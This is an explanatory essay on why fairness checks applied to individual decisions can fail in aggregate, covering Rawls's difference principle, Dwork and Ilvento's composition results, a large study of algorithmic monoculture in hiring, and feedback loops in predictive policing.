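Rawls's *difference principle* requires social and economic inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, this means choosing the feasible economic system under which the least advantaged class does best. The choice must be compatible with equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* accordingly calls the principle an application of maximin to a particular context, with particular limits.

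Computer scientists have often taken maximin out of that context and built it into individual systems. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that such proposals rely on an unstated and false assumption that society will satisfy the difference principle if each automated decision does.

The following example fails to show that fair decisions need not add up to a fair total. Suppose a committee awards stipends to two students, Dana and Eli, in two rounds. In the first round it can give Dana 2 and Eli 5, or give both 2. In the second it can give Dana 6 and Eli 2, or give both 2. In each round the unequal option does nothing for the student who gets less, so a strict reading of the difference principle would reject it. The committee would choose (2, 2) twice, for totals of (4, 4) instead of the (8, 7) it could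 have reached.

Both students end up with less in total, but each round's choice had already left one student worse off and the other no better off. In the first round, the unequal option gives Dana the same stipend and Eli a larger one. Maximin ranks the two options equally because the smallest stipend is 2 in both. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024), a paper on measuring how well search and recommendation systems serve people, points out that maximin ignores such gains because it depends only on the lowest value. The usual fix is *leximin*, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced. It compares the worst-off first, then the next worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. Leximin picks the unequal option in both rounds, for totals of (8, 7).

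The strict reading has some support in Rawls. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's remark that the difference principle contains an "implicit reference to equal division as a benchmark". If equality is the starting point and an inequality is justified only if it helps the least advantaged, Eli's extra 3 units aren't justified. But then the example shows only that the strict reading wastes resources, which is already clear from one round.

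An argument from lotteries has the same weakness. One lottery pays 1, 2 or 5, with chances of 20%, 60% and 20%, and another pays 1, 2 or 3 with the same chances. Over ten draws the first pays 24 on average and the second 20, so a rule that always chose the more even lottery would do badly in the long run. But the first lottery is at least as good in every case, so maximin gives no reason to reject it even for a single draw.

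A sound example needs a round in which the unequal option is worse for someone. Suppose the first round offers (1, 9) or (2, 2), and the second offers (9, 1) or (2, 2). Maximin and leximin both choose (2, 2) each time, since the worst-off person gets 2 instead of 1. The totals are (4, 4), but the rejected options add up to (10, 10), which is better for both people. The total therefore fails the standard badly, even though each round's choice met it on both the strict and the permissive reading.

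The reason is the order of two operations. Local maximin finds the lowest amount in each round and makes it as high as possible. Global maximin first adds up what each person gets over all the rounds and then looks for the lowest total. If xᵢ(t) is what person i gets in round t, then

minᵢ [xᵢ(1) + … + xᵢ(T)] ≥ minᵢ xᵢ(1) + … + minᵢ xᵢ(T)

The lowest total is never below the sum of the lowest amounts from each round, so local maximin guarantees everyone a minimum. In the example, nobody ends with less than 4. Local maximin can still miss a much better total because it ignores gains in one round that make up for losses in another. If the same person would be worst off under every option in every round, the lowest total equals the sum of the lowest amounts, and choosing by maximin each time also gives the best total.

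Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026) trace many disputes about combining two dimensions, such as risk and time, to a common cause they call the "monotonicity problem". They count the dispute over whether fairness concerns people's chances or their results as one of these.

The objection that fair decisions can add up to an unfair total is older than algorithmic fairness. *Objections to John Rawls's difference principle* (Edward, 2026) summarises a 1985 paper by D. W. Haslett in which a society makes three economic choices in succession. If the society applies the difference principle to each choice, the worst-off group ends up with less in total than if the society had always chosen the largest gain for all groups combined. The society can't plan the three choices together because it doesn't know what the later ones will be. Designers of algorithms often don't know what later decisions will be either,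 so they may be unable to apply maximin to the total even if that is the right thing to do.

### When the same people keep losing

Whether local maximin goes wrong depends on how losses in different rounds are spread across people. Suppose a system can either give everyone 1 unit in each round, or give 5 units to 80% of people and nothing to the rest. The worst-off get 1 unit under the sure payment and 0 under the gamble, so maximin chooses the sure payment. After ten rounds, everyone has 10 units.

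If a fresh random draw decides the losers in each round, the gamble gives people 40 on average. A person ends up with less than 10 only if they win at most once in ten rounds, which has a probability of 0.2¹⁰ + 10 × 0.8 × 0.2⁹, or about four in a million. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance that nobody ends up worse off than under the sure payment is above 99%.

In a country of 10 million, though, about 42 people would, so a rule that looks only at the single worst-off person would still choose the sure payment, even when applied to the ten-round total. Rawls had a group in mind. *Who are the least advantaged?* observes that most writers have settled for the leximin version, which looks at the worst-off individual, although Rawls clearly meant a "limited aggregative principle". Any group of reasonable size would average far more than 10 under the gamble, so Rawls's version would choose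 the gamble.

Using groups creates its own aggregation problem, which Edward credits to J. E. J. Altham. Suppose three groups of equal size would have 2, 8 and 9 in one economy and 3, 4 and 9 in another. The difference principle chooses the second economy, because its poorest group has 3 rather than 2. If an official merges the two poorer groups and uses their average, the merged group has 5 in the first economy and 3.5 in the second, so the principle chooses the first, even though nobody's situation has changed.

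Now suppose that the same fifth of people lose in every round, perhaps because the system misreads something in their records. After ten rounds they have nothing, while everyone else has 50. The sure payment would have given them 10, so maximin gave the right choice both in each round and for the total.

Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose that people who lose in one round have a 60% chance of losing in the next, and people who win have a 10% chance of losing. On average 20% still lose in each round, as before. But the chance of ending below 10 rises from about four in a million to about one in 150. In a country of 10 million, that is about 65,000 people instead of 42. In all of these cases, 80% of people get 5 and 20% get nothing in any single round, so an auditor has to follow individuals from round to round to tell the cases apart.

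Taxing the winners can also help permanent losers without giving up the gamble. For every 100 people, the gamble leaves 80 with 50 units each and 20 with none. A tax of 10 units on each winner raises 800, enough to give each loser 40. Everyone then has 40, compared with 10 under the sure payment. A real tax would reduce the total somewhat, which this calculation ignores, but the total would have to fall by three quarters before equal shares dropped to 10.

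*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a published response to Franke, agrees that applying the difference principle locally is not enough to make society fair, and supports this with examples and simulations. It then suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may reduce inequality more effectively, and it questions how practical Rawls's principles are. The tax example supports the first suggestion, since a transfer can change people's totals whatever combination of decisions produced them. Local decisions still matter, because no later payment can replace a kidney or a year of liberty that someone was denied.

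### Equal rates in every department

Demographic parity can also hold in each part of a system but fail in the whole. Suppose a university has two departments, one that admits 80% of its applicants and one that admits 20%. Each department admits two groups at the same rate, but the groups apply to the departments in opposite proportions, so their overall admission rates differ.

| | Group A applies | Group A admitted | Group B applies | Group B admitted |
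| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department admitting 80% | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Department admitting 20% | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Whole university | 100 | 68 | 100 | 32 |

Each department passes the test by admitting both groups at the same rate, but the university's overall admission rates for the two groups differ by 36 points. A group's overall rate is an average of the departments' rates, weighted by where the group applies, so the overall rates generally match only if the groups apply to the departments in the same proportions or the departments all have the same admission rate. Equal opportunity has the same weakness. If every applicant in the table is qualified, the gap among qualified applicants is also 36 points.

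The same effect can occur across years instead of departments. A lender might approve 80% of applicants in good years and 20% in bad ones, with no difference between groups in any year. If group A applies mostly in good years and group B mostly in bad ones, their overall approval rates can again differ by 36 points. Equal totals can also hide unequal parts, as in the Barcelona recruitment audit.

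Individual fairness adds up better, but only under some conditions. If the same people take part in every round and the distance between them stays fixed, a gap in their chances that stays within the limit each time also stays within it on average. But two nearly identical students who apply to different departments can have chances of 80% and 20%, even though each department treats its own applicants alike, because nobody compares applicants across the university.

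Whether the university's total is unfair depends on why the departments differ. If the selective department has few places because it needs expensive laboratories, and the groups have freely chosen different subjects, the gap may be acceptable. It looks worse if schools steered group B away from the less selective subject. Neither department can remove the gap alone without admitting the groups at different rates, but the university could remove it by giving each department 50 places. Each has 100 applicants, so half of each group would be admitted, and both departments would still treat the groups alike. A test of either department's admissions would not examine this decision about the number of places.

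### Rawls's basic structure and Nozick's objection to patterns

Rawls would have agreed with much of this. He wrote in 1974 that maximin is a principle for the large scale, not for small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. He applied his principles to the *basic structure* of society. Shenoy and Martin, in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, define this as the arrangement of major social institutions, viewed in terms of how they divide the advantages of social cooperation. The Prindle Institute (2026) lists its parts as the political constitution, an independent judiciary, legally recognised forms of property, the economy and the family. On this view, a tax system should be judged by how it and the other institutions together affect people's lifetime prospects, but this test doesn't apply to a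 single loan.

It is hard to say where the basic structure ends. Freeman (2024) holds that the difference principle applies to much of property and contract law but not to all of tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs. He is replying to Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana, who would extend the principle to torts. Even on their view, the principle would shape the rules under which a lender makes contracts, but it wouldn't follow that each refusal of a loan has to benefit the least advantaged.

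*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) argues that Rawls's principles should also apply at a smaller scale, because companies are part of society and their actions seriously affect how it is structured. It accepts that the principles aren't meant to govern every algorithmic decision. Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, uses Rawls's idea of the basic structure to analyse digital systems that influence society as a whole, and concludes that regulation alone can't deal with their effects.

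There is a good case for counting some systems as part of the basic structure, and a government algorithm that set everyone's taxes and benefits would surely belong to it. But size doesn't restore the aggregation property. The algorithm's effects would still combine with those of housing, schools and employers, so maximin applied to taxes alone could go wrong as it did in the choice of (2, 2). Two large companies that each applied maximin to their own customers could likewise reject (1, 9) and (9, 1) and leave everyone with less. If they can't coordinate, the rule has to come from an institution that can affect both.

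Robert Nozick thought that principles of this kind fail at any scale. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he attacked *patterned* principles, which require people's shares to follow some characteristic such as need or merit, and also principles that judge a distribution only by its final shape, such as the difference principle. His example starts with any distribution the reader thinks fair. A million people then each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. The people who didn't pay have lost nothing, but the original pattern is gone. Nozick argued that a state could preserve it only by forbidding such exchanges or by continually taking back the gains.

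This is a serious objection to correcting every round. In the example of Ann and Bob, an official who insisted on the pooled answer would have to take 1.7 units from Ann and give them to someone with no claim to them. The objection has less force against a tax whose rules everyone knows beforehand, the kind of institution Rawls had in mind. People can then make whatever exchanges they like, and the tax applies to the result without reversing any of them. Nozick would still have objected to the tax. He also rejected the defence that the principle applies only to large institutions, and asked whether a family should hold back its other children for the sake of the least talented one.

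Nozick's own theory has the aggregation property by construction. Under it, any outcome that arises by just steps from a just starting point is itself just, so an auditor who approved the starting point and every step would have nothing left to check. The total is easy to judge only because the theory sets no standard for totals. If everyone freely joined a gamble and the same fifth of people lost ten times in a row, the losers would have no complaint under Nozick's theory, even if they ended with nothing and everyone else had 50.

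## When several algorithms make up one system

A job seeker deals with several algorithms. One chooses the adverts she sees, others screen her applications, and each may belong to a different company that tests it separately. Combining several decision rules into one system is called *composition*. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved that fair rules can combine into an unfair system, and that rules that look unfair can sometimes combine into a fair one. Testing each rule separately therefore can't show whether the whole system is fair.

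Dwork and Ilvento worked mainly with individual fairness, under which two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between them. This distance measures how different the two people are for a particular purpose, so they can be identical as job candidates but very different as furniture buyers.

### Two adverts competing for one space

Suppose a website has one space for an advert. One advertiser is recruiting for a job and another sells household goods. Each bids for a visitor at random, with a chance it has fixed for that visitor. If both bid, the household advertiser offers more and wins. Let p be the chance that the household advertiser bids for a particular visitor, and p′ the chance that the job advertiser does. The visitor sees the job advert only if the household advertiser doesn't bid, which has a chance of 1 − p, and the job advertiser does. The two bid independently,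 so

P(visitor sees the job advert) = (1 − p)p′

Ines and Joan are equally qualified, so the job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.5. Ines has just moved house, so the household advertiser bids for her with probability 0.6 and for Joan with probability 0.2. This is also fair, as long as their distance as buyers of household goods is at least 0.4. But the job advert appears only when the household advertiser doesn't bid, so Ines sees it with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and Joan with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Their distance as candidates is zero, so individual fairness requires these probabilities to be equal.

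Changing who wins when both advertisers bid would not solve the general problem. Dwork and Ilvento proved that, for any two purposes, there are bidding rules that are fair separately but unfair together, however the website breaks ties. (The proof excludes the special case where any two people are either identical or wholly unlike.) The theorem shows that such rules exist, but not how often advertisers use them. Dwork and Ilvento cite field research by Lambrecht and Tucker, who found that job adverts meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because advertisers competed harder for some people's attention.

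The job advertiser can't easily fix this alone. If it notices that too few women see its advert and bids more for all women, it reaches more women who aren't mothers, but the household advertiser still outbids it for new mothers. Women overall can then see the advert at the same rate as men while mothers still rarely see it. The employer may not know which women are mothers, and the law may forbid it to ask. A dishonest employer could also use this effect to keep women from seeing an advert for a technical job. It could advertise a second job that suits more of the women, with only one opening, and let that advert take the space.

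As a remedy, Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing the task at random before classifying anyone. The website first picks one advertiser, using the same probabilities for every visitor, and then runs only that advertiser's rule. The table shows what happens if the website picks by tossing a fair coin.

| | Ines | Joan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees the job advert, household advertiser wins ties | 0.2 | 0.4 |
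| Sees the job advert, website picks the advertiser first | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sees either advert, household advertiser wins ties | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sees either advert, website picks the advertiser first | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The advertisers don't have to share data or change their rules. But the space stays empty more often, because the website no longer turns to the other advertiser when the first one declines to bid. If a weighted coin picked the job advertiser 60% of the time, each woman would have a 0.3 chance of seeing the job advert, which matches the previous average. Only the household advertiser would lose, as its chances of reaching the two women would fall from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.24 and 0.08.

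Sometimes the competition can be removed instead. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of a school that offers free breakfast at the same time as a class for a college entrance test. Hungry students will probably choose breakfast, so the school should hand out breakfasts that they can take to the class.

### The outcome that matters to people

Colleges don't compete for a single space in this way, since a student can apply to several and accept one offer. What matters most to her is probably whether at least one college admits her. Dwork and Ilvento call this the *salient outcome*, the result on which to measure fairness. If each college decides independently, and college i admits a student with a chance of pᵢ, then

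P(at least one admits her) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Two students each apply to the same five colleges. Each college independently admits the first with a chance of 0.1 and the second with a chance of 0.2. Fairness allows these chances to differ by at most the distance between the students, which is 0.1, so every college is fair. But the chance of at least one place is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 for the first student and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 for the second, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 26. It peaks at about 27 points with six or seven colleges and drops below 10 again only with 22 or more. Dwork and Ilvento expect students to apply to perhaps five or ten, where the gap is close to its peak.

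Combining decisions can also narrow a gap. If two colleges independently admit one student with a chance of 0.6 and another with a chance of 0.7, the students' chances of at least one place are 0.84 and 0.91, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. Dwork and Ilvento proved more generally that if a set of colleges is fair on this measure and gives everyone at least an even chance of a place, adding another fair college that gives everyone at least an even chance keeps the system fair.

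Both calculations assume that the students apply to the same colleges. If two students each have a 0.2 chance of admission at each college, but one can afford two application fees and the other eight, their chances of getting at least one place are 36% and 83%, even though no college has treated them differently.

It is debatable whether the 26-point gap is unfair. Dwork and Ilvento apply the same distance to a single college's decision and to the combined result of all five. But a 10-point limit on how differently one college may treat two students doesn't obviously imply the same limit on their chances of going to college at all. Someone has to make that second judgement separately, and no single college is in a position to do so.

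The outcome that matters can also depend on several decisions all going well. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a university admits ten equally qualified students, two of whom can already pay. The aid office can't fund everyone, so it gives each of the ten the same chance, say 40%, of a full award. Both offices treat the ten students alike, but the two who can pay will attend with or without aid, while each of the other eight has a 40% chance of attending. If attendance is the outcome that matters, the aid office should have considered the students' own money, even though that means treating them differently.

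Group measures can give a false alarm when decisions combine. Suppose a college gives everyone in group B a 75% chance of admission. In group A, it admits half the applicants for certain and gives the other half a 50% chance, so both groups average 75%. If everyone applies to two such colleges, the average chance of getting at least one place is 87.5% in group A and 93.75% in group B. Demographic parity now fails, as it did for the university in the previous section even though each department passed. Yet the widest gap between any two applicants' chances has halved, from 50 percentage points to 25.

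### When one person's chance depends on another's

So far, accepting one person has not affected anyone else's chances. Now suppose an employer interviews ten equally good candidates in order and hires the first who passes, and each has a 50% chance of passing. The first candidate gets the job half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and the tenth about once in a thousand. The employer gives everyone it interviews the same test, but most of the unfairness comes from the order. People with friends at the company are likely to hear about the job first and so be interviewed early.

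Shuffling the list solves this. Dwork and Ilvento proved that the whole process is individually fair if the employer puts everyone in a random order, applies a fair rule until it has filled its places, and takes everyone left once there are only as many candidates as unfilled places. Each of the ten candidates above would have a 10% chance. But the employer needs the full list before it starts. If it has to decide as candidates arrive, without controlling their order or knowing how many will come, no method of filling a fixed number of places is fair in every case.

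A quota can also give equally able people different chances of getting in. Suppose a programme has 100 places and must give half of them to group A. Fifty people from group A and 250 from group B apply, with the same spread of ability in each group. All 50 applicants from group A get in, but only one in five from group B.

Dwork and Ilvento contrast this with differential privacy, a guarantee that the result of a computation depends little on any one person's data. If a hospital publishes several such results, the total loss of privacy is at most the sum of the separate losses. No equally simple limit applies when fair decisions are combined, because a gap can grow or shrink depending on the number of decisions and how they combine.

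### Ten employers and one vendor

The formula for "at least one" assumes that decisions are independent. They are not independent under *algorithmic monoculture*, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on similar ones. Suppose everyone in a group applies to ten employers, and each employer rejects half the group. The table compares ten employers who decide independently with ten who use the same algorithm.

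| | Independent employers | Identical algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of applicants each employer rejects | 50% | 50% |
| Average number of acceptances per person | 5 | 5 |
| People whom all ten reject | 0.1% | 50% |
| People whom all ten accept | 0.1% | 50% |

*Systemic rejection* happens when every decision-maker to whom a person applied rejects that person. If ten employers each reject an applicant independently with probability 0.5, the chance of systemic rejection is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. An auditor who checked each employer separately would find the same figures in both columns and would have to follow individuals to tell the two cases apart, as with the people who lost repeatedly in the previous section.

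The second column isn't obviously worse overall. If "accept" means that a recruiter will look at the application, and each of the ten employers has one vacancy, then at most ten people will get jobs in either case. Monoculture affects whom the recruiters consider and whether the same people miss out again next time. If the algorithm is accurate, it repeatedly rejects people who would do the jobs badly, but if it is wrong about someone, she loses ten chances instead of one.

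Employers also have a reason to share a tool. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models employers who choose between a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but common to everyone who buys it, and their own, which is less accurate but private. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider three objections to monoculture and warn against condemning it by a quick analogy with agriculture. A field planted with one crop can fail all at once, but we can't infer from this whether employers who share a good test treat applicants worse than employers who rely on ten idiosyncratic recruiters.

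### Four million job applications

The best evidence on how a shared vendor affects applicants comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and contain 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers in 11 industries.

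Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 online games, which are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection, because a position received 2,404 applications on average and recruiters could not read them all.

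They tested for discrimination with the *four-fifths rule*, which American regulators use when deciding what to investigate. A position has *adverse impact* on a group if the group's selection rate is below 80% of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all the applications combined, the models recommended 58.3% of those from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the vendor passes. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same result.

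But the rule is meant for one job at a time, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test for each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They corrected for the number of tests because some positions would fail by chance.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
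| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Further recommendations at the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article on the study, illustrates the effect of pooling with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. In these data, pooling seems to have hidden disparities mainly by mixing the positions with large gaps into a much larger number with small ones. Cancelling probably mattered less, because only 4 of 877 positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Pooling by occupation also hid most of the disparities, and the ratio for a whole occupation fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

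As in the Barcelona recruitment audit, similar overall rates hid disparities in the parts, so testing the whole system is not always stricter than testing each part. The position is the more relevant unit for applicants here, because a Black applicant rejected by a finance employer gains nothing when the same vendor recommends other Black applicants for warehouse work.

Harver, which owns pymetrics, has not answered the findings directly. It did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Harver's undated *Summary of Bias Audit Results* describes an audit by BABL AI for New York City's hiring-algorithm law. Official guidance on the law appears to let auditors merge data from many employers. According to the summary, the assessments met the required standards, and candidates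 from different racial groups had nearly equal chances of advancing. This is compatible with the study, which also found that the assessments passed when the data were pooled.

Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before clients use it. Outside researchers paid by the company inspected seven models and found that it had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told the trade publication HR Dive that she had expected the algorithms to be an example of best practice. Her co-author Dan Jurafsky said the team doesn't yet know what causes the disparities, according to Stanford University (2026).

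### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also followed individuals from one application to the next. To measure how far the models' decisions were linked, they compared the observed rate of systemic rejection with an *independence baseline*. For someone who applied to positions X, Y and Z, the baseline is the product of the three positions' rejection rates. This is the chance that three people, one picked at random from each position's applicants, would all be rejected.

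The models rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten from all ten. For every number of applications, the share rejected everywhere was significantly above the baseline. As a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions and fewer than 0.02% from all ten. The study's baseline differs somewhat because it uses each position's actual rejection rate.

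The 10% figure is based on much more data than the 4% figure. The records include 35,712 people who applied to four positions and only 522 who applied to ten, so 4% is about 21 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to just one pymetrics position. The study counts positions, so some of the rest may have applied more than once to the same employer.

The vendor's decisions could be linked in two ways. Employers occasionally used exactly the same model. The study found 42 such models, but very few people applied to two employers that shared one. More often, different models used the same data. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone who plays badly once carries those results into every pymetrics application during that time.

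A rate above the baseline doesn't establish that the shared vendor caused the extra rejections, because the baseline treats applicants as interchangeable when they actually differ. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80% chance with any employer and the other half have a 20% chance because they are less suited to the work. If ten employers judge them independently, with no shared algorithm, each will accept about half of all applicants, but about 5% of applicants will be rejected by all ten, compared with a baseline of 0.1%. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell whether the people whom every model rejected would have done the jobs well.

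Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Systemic rejection in that experiment was close to the baseline. Among applicants with four applications, 28.9% got no reply from any employer, compared with 33.3% expected under independence. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore be specific to hiring through one vendor. But Kline and colleagues wrote the applications to be about equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in quality that would link employers' decisions. They also rarely sent the same application to several companies, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat applications that shared a name and certain other details as coming from one person. The experiment would probably have been close to the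 baseline whether or not the employers used algorithms.

A simulation in the same study gives better evidence about what an applicant could do. Because an algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, pymetrics could run 939 past applicants through 495 models, including models for jobs they had never applied to. The person who did worst still got recommendations from 52 models. The researchers then assumed that each person applied only to positions linked to their real ones by shared applicants. People would then need 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

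The study is also limited to one vendor that uses games, and résumé screening may work differently. The data end in 2022, and vendors have since begun building hiring tools on language models. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, which the researchers think led them to undercount adverse impact. They also don't know whom the employers hired. Under American law, adverse impact can justify an investigation but doesn't by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. The researchers could not determine whether a less discriminatory model would have met the same business need.

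### Adding more lenders

If rejection by every firm is the problem, having more firms might help. Ray and colleagues, who distinguish *firm-level fairness* from *systemic fairness* across a whole market, tested this in simulated lending. They assigned each of 1,000 people a probability of repaying, which was lower on average in one group, the "protected group". In each of 50 periods, 100 people applied for loans. Each lender estimated, with some error, each applicant's chance of repaying and approved those above its cut-off. Ray and colleagues measured the gap between the groups by equal opportunity.

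Raising a single lender's cut-off widened the gap between the groups. Adding a second lender to the market made the systemic gap smaller than either lender's gap would have been alone. In a further test, two lenders each set a stricter cut-off for a different group. The systemic gap was smaller than when both were stricter with the protected group, so the two biases partly offset each other, which is consistent with Dwork and Ilvento's result about unfair rules. The offset doesn't make either lender's conduct acceptable, and it doesn't help anyone who applies to only one of them.

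Ray and colleagues then simulated 20 lenders and 100,000 people. When everyone applied to all 20, the gap was small because most people who would repay found a lender. When people in the protected group applied to only three lenders, chosen at random, the gap widened, although no lender had changed its rules. It narrowed again when they chose their three from the half of lenders with lower cut-offs. Ray and colleagues suggest that governments could reduce the cost of applying or encourage new lenders to enter the market.

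The second suggestion depends on lenders judging applicants separately. Suppose each of two lenders approves 80% of the people who would repay in one group and 60% in the other. If the lenders' errors are independent, these people's chances of getting at least one loan are 96% and 84%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 12. If the second lender buys its scores from the same vendor as the first and uses the same cut-off, it approves the same people, and the gap stays at 20 points.

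## How decisions in one round change the next

A university's departments can each admit students fairly and still produce an unfair total, even if no admission affects a later one. Feedback adds another way for fair rounds to lead to unfair results, because each round's decisions can change the records or the people that the next round starts from. Researchers have mostly studied this with models in which they choose the rule that links one round to the next. Some of these models end in permanent inequality even though every round passes a local fairness test, while in others feedback closes the gap.

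### Patrols that produce their own records

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can decide where to send officers. Its records include crimes that residents report, which can come from anywhere, and crimes that officers discover, which come only from the places they patrol. If the software learns from discovered crimes, its forecasts affect which crimes it later has on record, much as a lender's refusals affect which repayments it sees.

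Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn. A police force has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The other district adds nothing that day, because no officer was there to see a crime.

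Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, so that a patrol discovers one with probability λ in either. If the urn holds n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the chance that the next ball added is red is

n_A λ / (n_A λ + n_B λ) = n_A / (n_A + n_B)

The crime rate cancels out, leaving A's current share of the records. On average, A's share therefore stays where it is, and more patrolling does not move it towards one half. If the urn starts with 60 records for A and 40 for B, A will receive about 60% of patrols in the long run, give or take five points. If it starts with one record each, the first few patrols strongly affect the outcome, and A's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. There is a 40% chance that one of the districts will end up with more than four fifths of the patrols. The long-run average depends on the starting records and on early luck, so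 the system is not ergodic.

Unequal crime rates make this worse. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues aim for patrols in proportion to crime, which would give A 10/21 of them, or 47.6%. But when A has 47.6% of the records, the chance that the next record comes from A is only 45.2%. A's share tends to fall in this way from any starting point between 0% and 100%, and in the limit B gets every patrol.

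Patrols can take a very long time to approach that limit. With these crime rates and 100 records for each district at the start, B would need roughly 8,650 records before it received 60% of patrols, and about three trillion before it received 90%. The drift is much faster if crime rates differ more, or if old records expire and each new one therefore counts for more. Ensign and colleagues used the urn to simulate two districts of Oakland, California, that started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. The estimated rates of drug crime justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. Each record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and over 1,000 days the share of patrols sent to the first district moved towards 100%.

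Reports from residents limit the feedback because they come from both districts wherever the officer goes. If reports and discoveries count equally, and residents report crime at its true rate, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols in the long run, only three percentage points too many.

For discovered crimes, they propose discarding some records at random. The system keeps a record from A with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and a record from B with a probability equal to A's share. If A gets 90% of patrols, the system keeps 10% of A's discoveries and 90% of B's. Let x be A's share of patrols. The chance of adding a record on a given day is then x · λ_A · (1 − x) for A and (1 − x) · λ_B · x for B. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so records build up in the ratio of λ_A to λ_B, and the urn settles on the true proportions.

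A police force could apply this correction without access to the software's workings, because only the input changes. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol, a commercial system that models crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks. The corrected forecasts fluctuated widely around the right proportions. The method wastes data when patrols are already lopsided. If one of two districts with equal crime rates gets 99% of patrols, the method discards about 98% of discovered crimes. It also assumes that officers discover crime at the rate it happens. If they stop and search more people in one district, the correction leaves that difference in the records.

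### A simulated Baltimore and a trial in Los Angeles

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore's recorded crimes from January 2019 onwards. On each simulated day, a program assigned 40 or 400 officers to neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their assigned neighbourhood, and the program added the detected crimes to its records before the next day's assignment.

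They compared PredPol with hot-spot mapping, an older method that sends officers wherever recorded crimes cluster. One version of the mapping used a month of records and another used a year or more. They ran each method for 300 days, 20 times, in eight settings that varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six, it had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime, making it the fairest method on average over 300 days. But inequality among neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with six under the one-month mapping and three under the longer one. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol could lose this advantage over a longer period.

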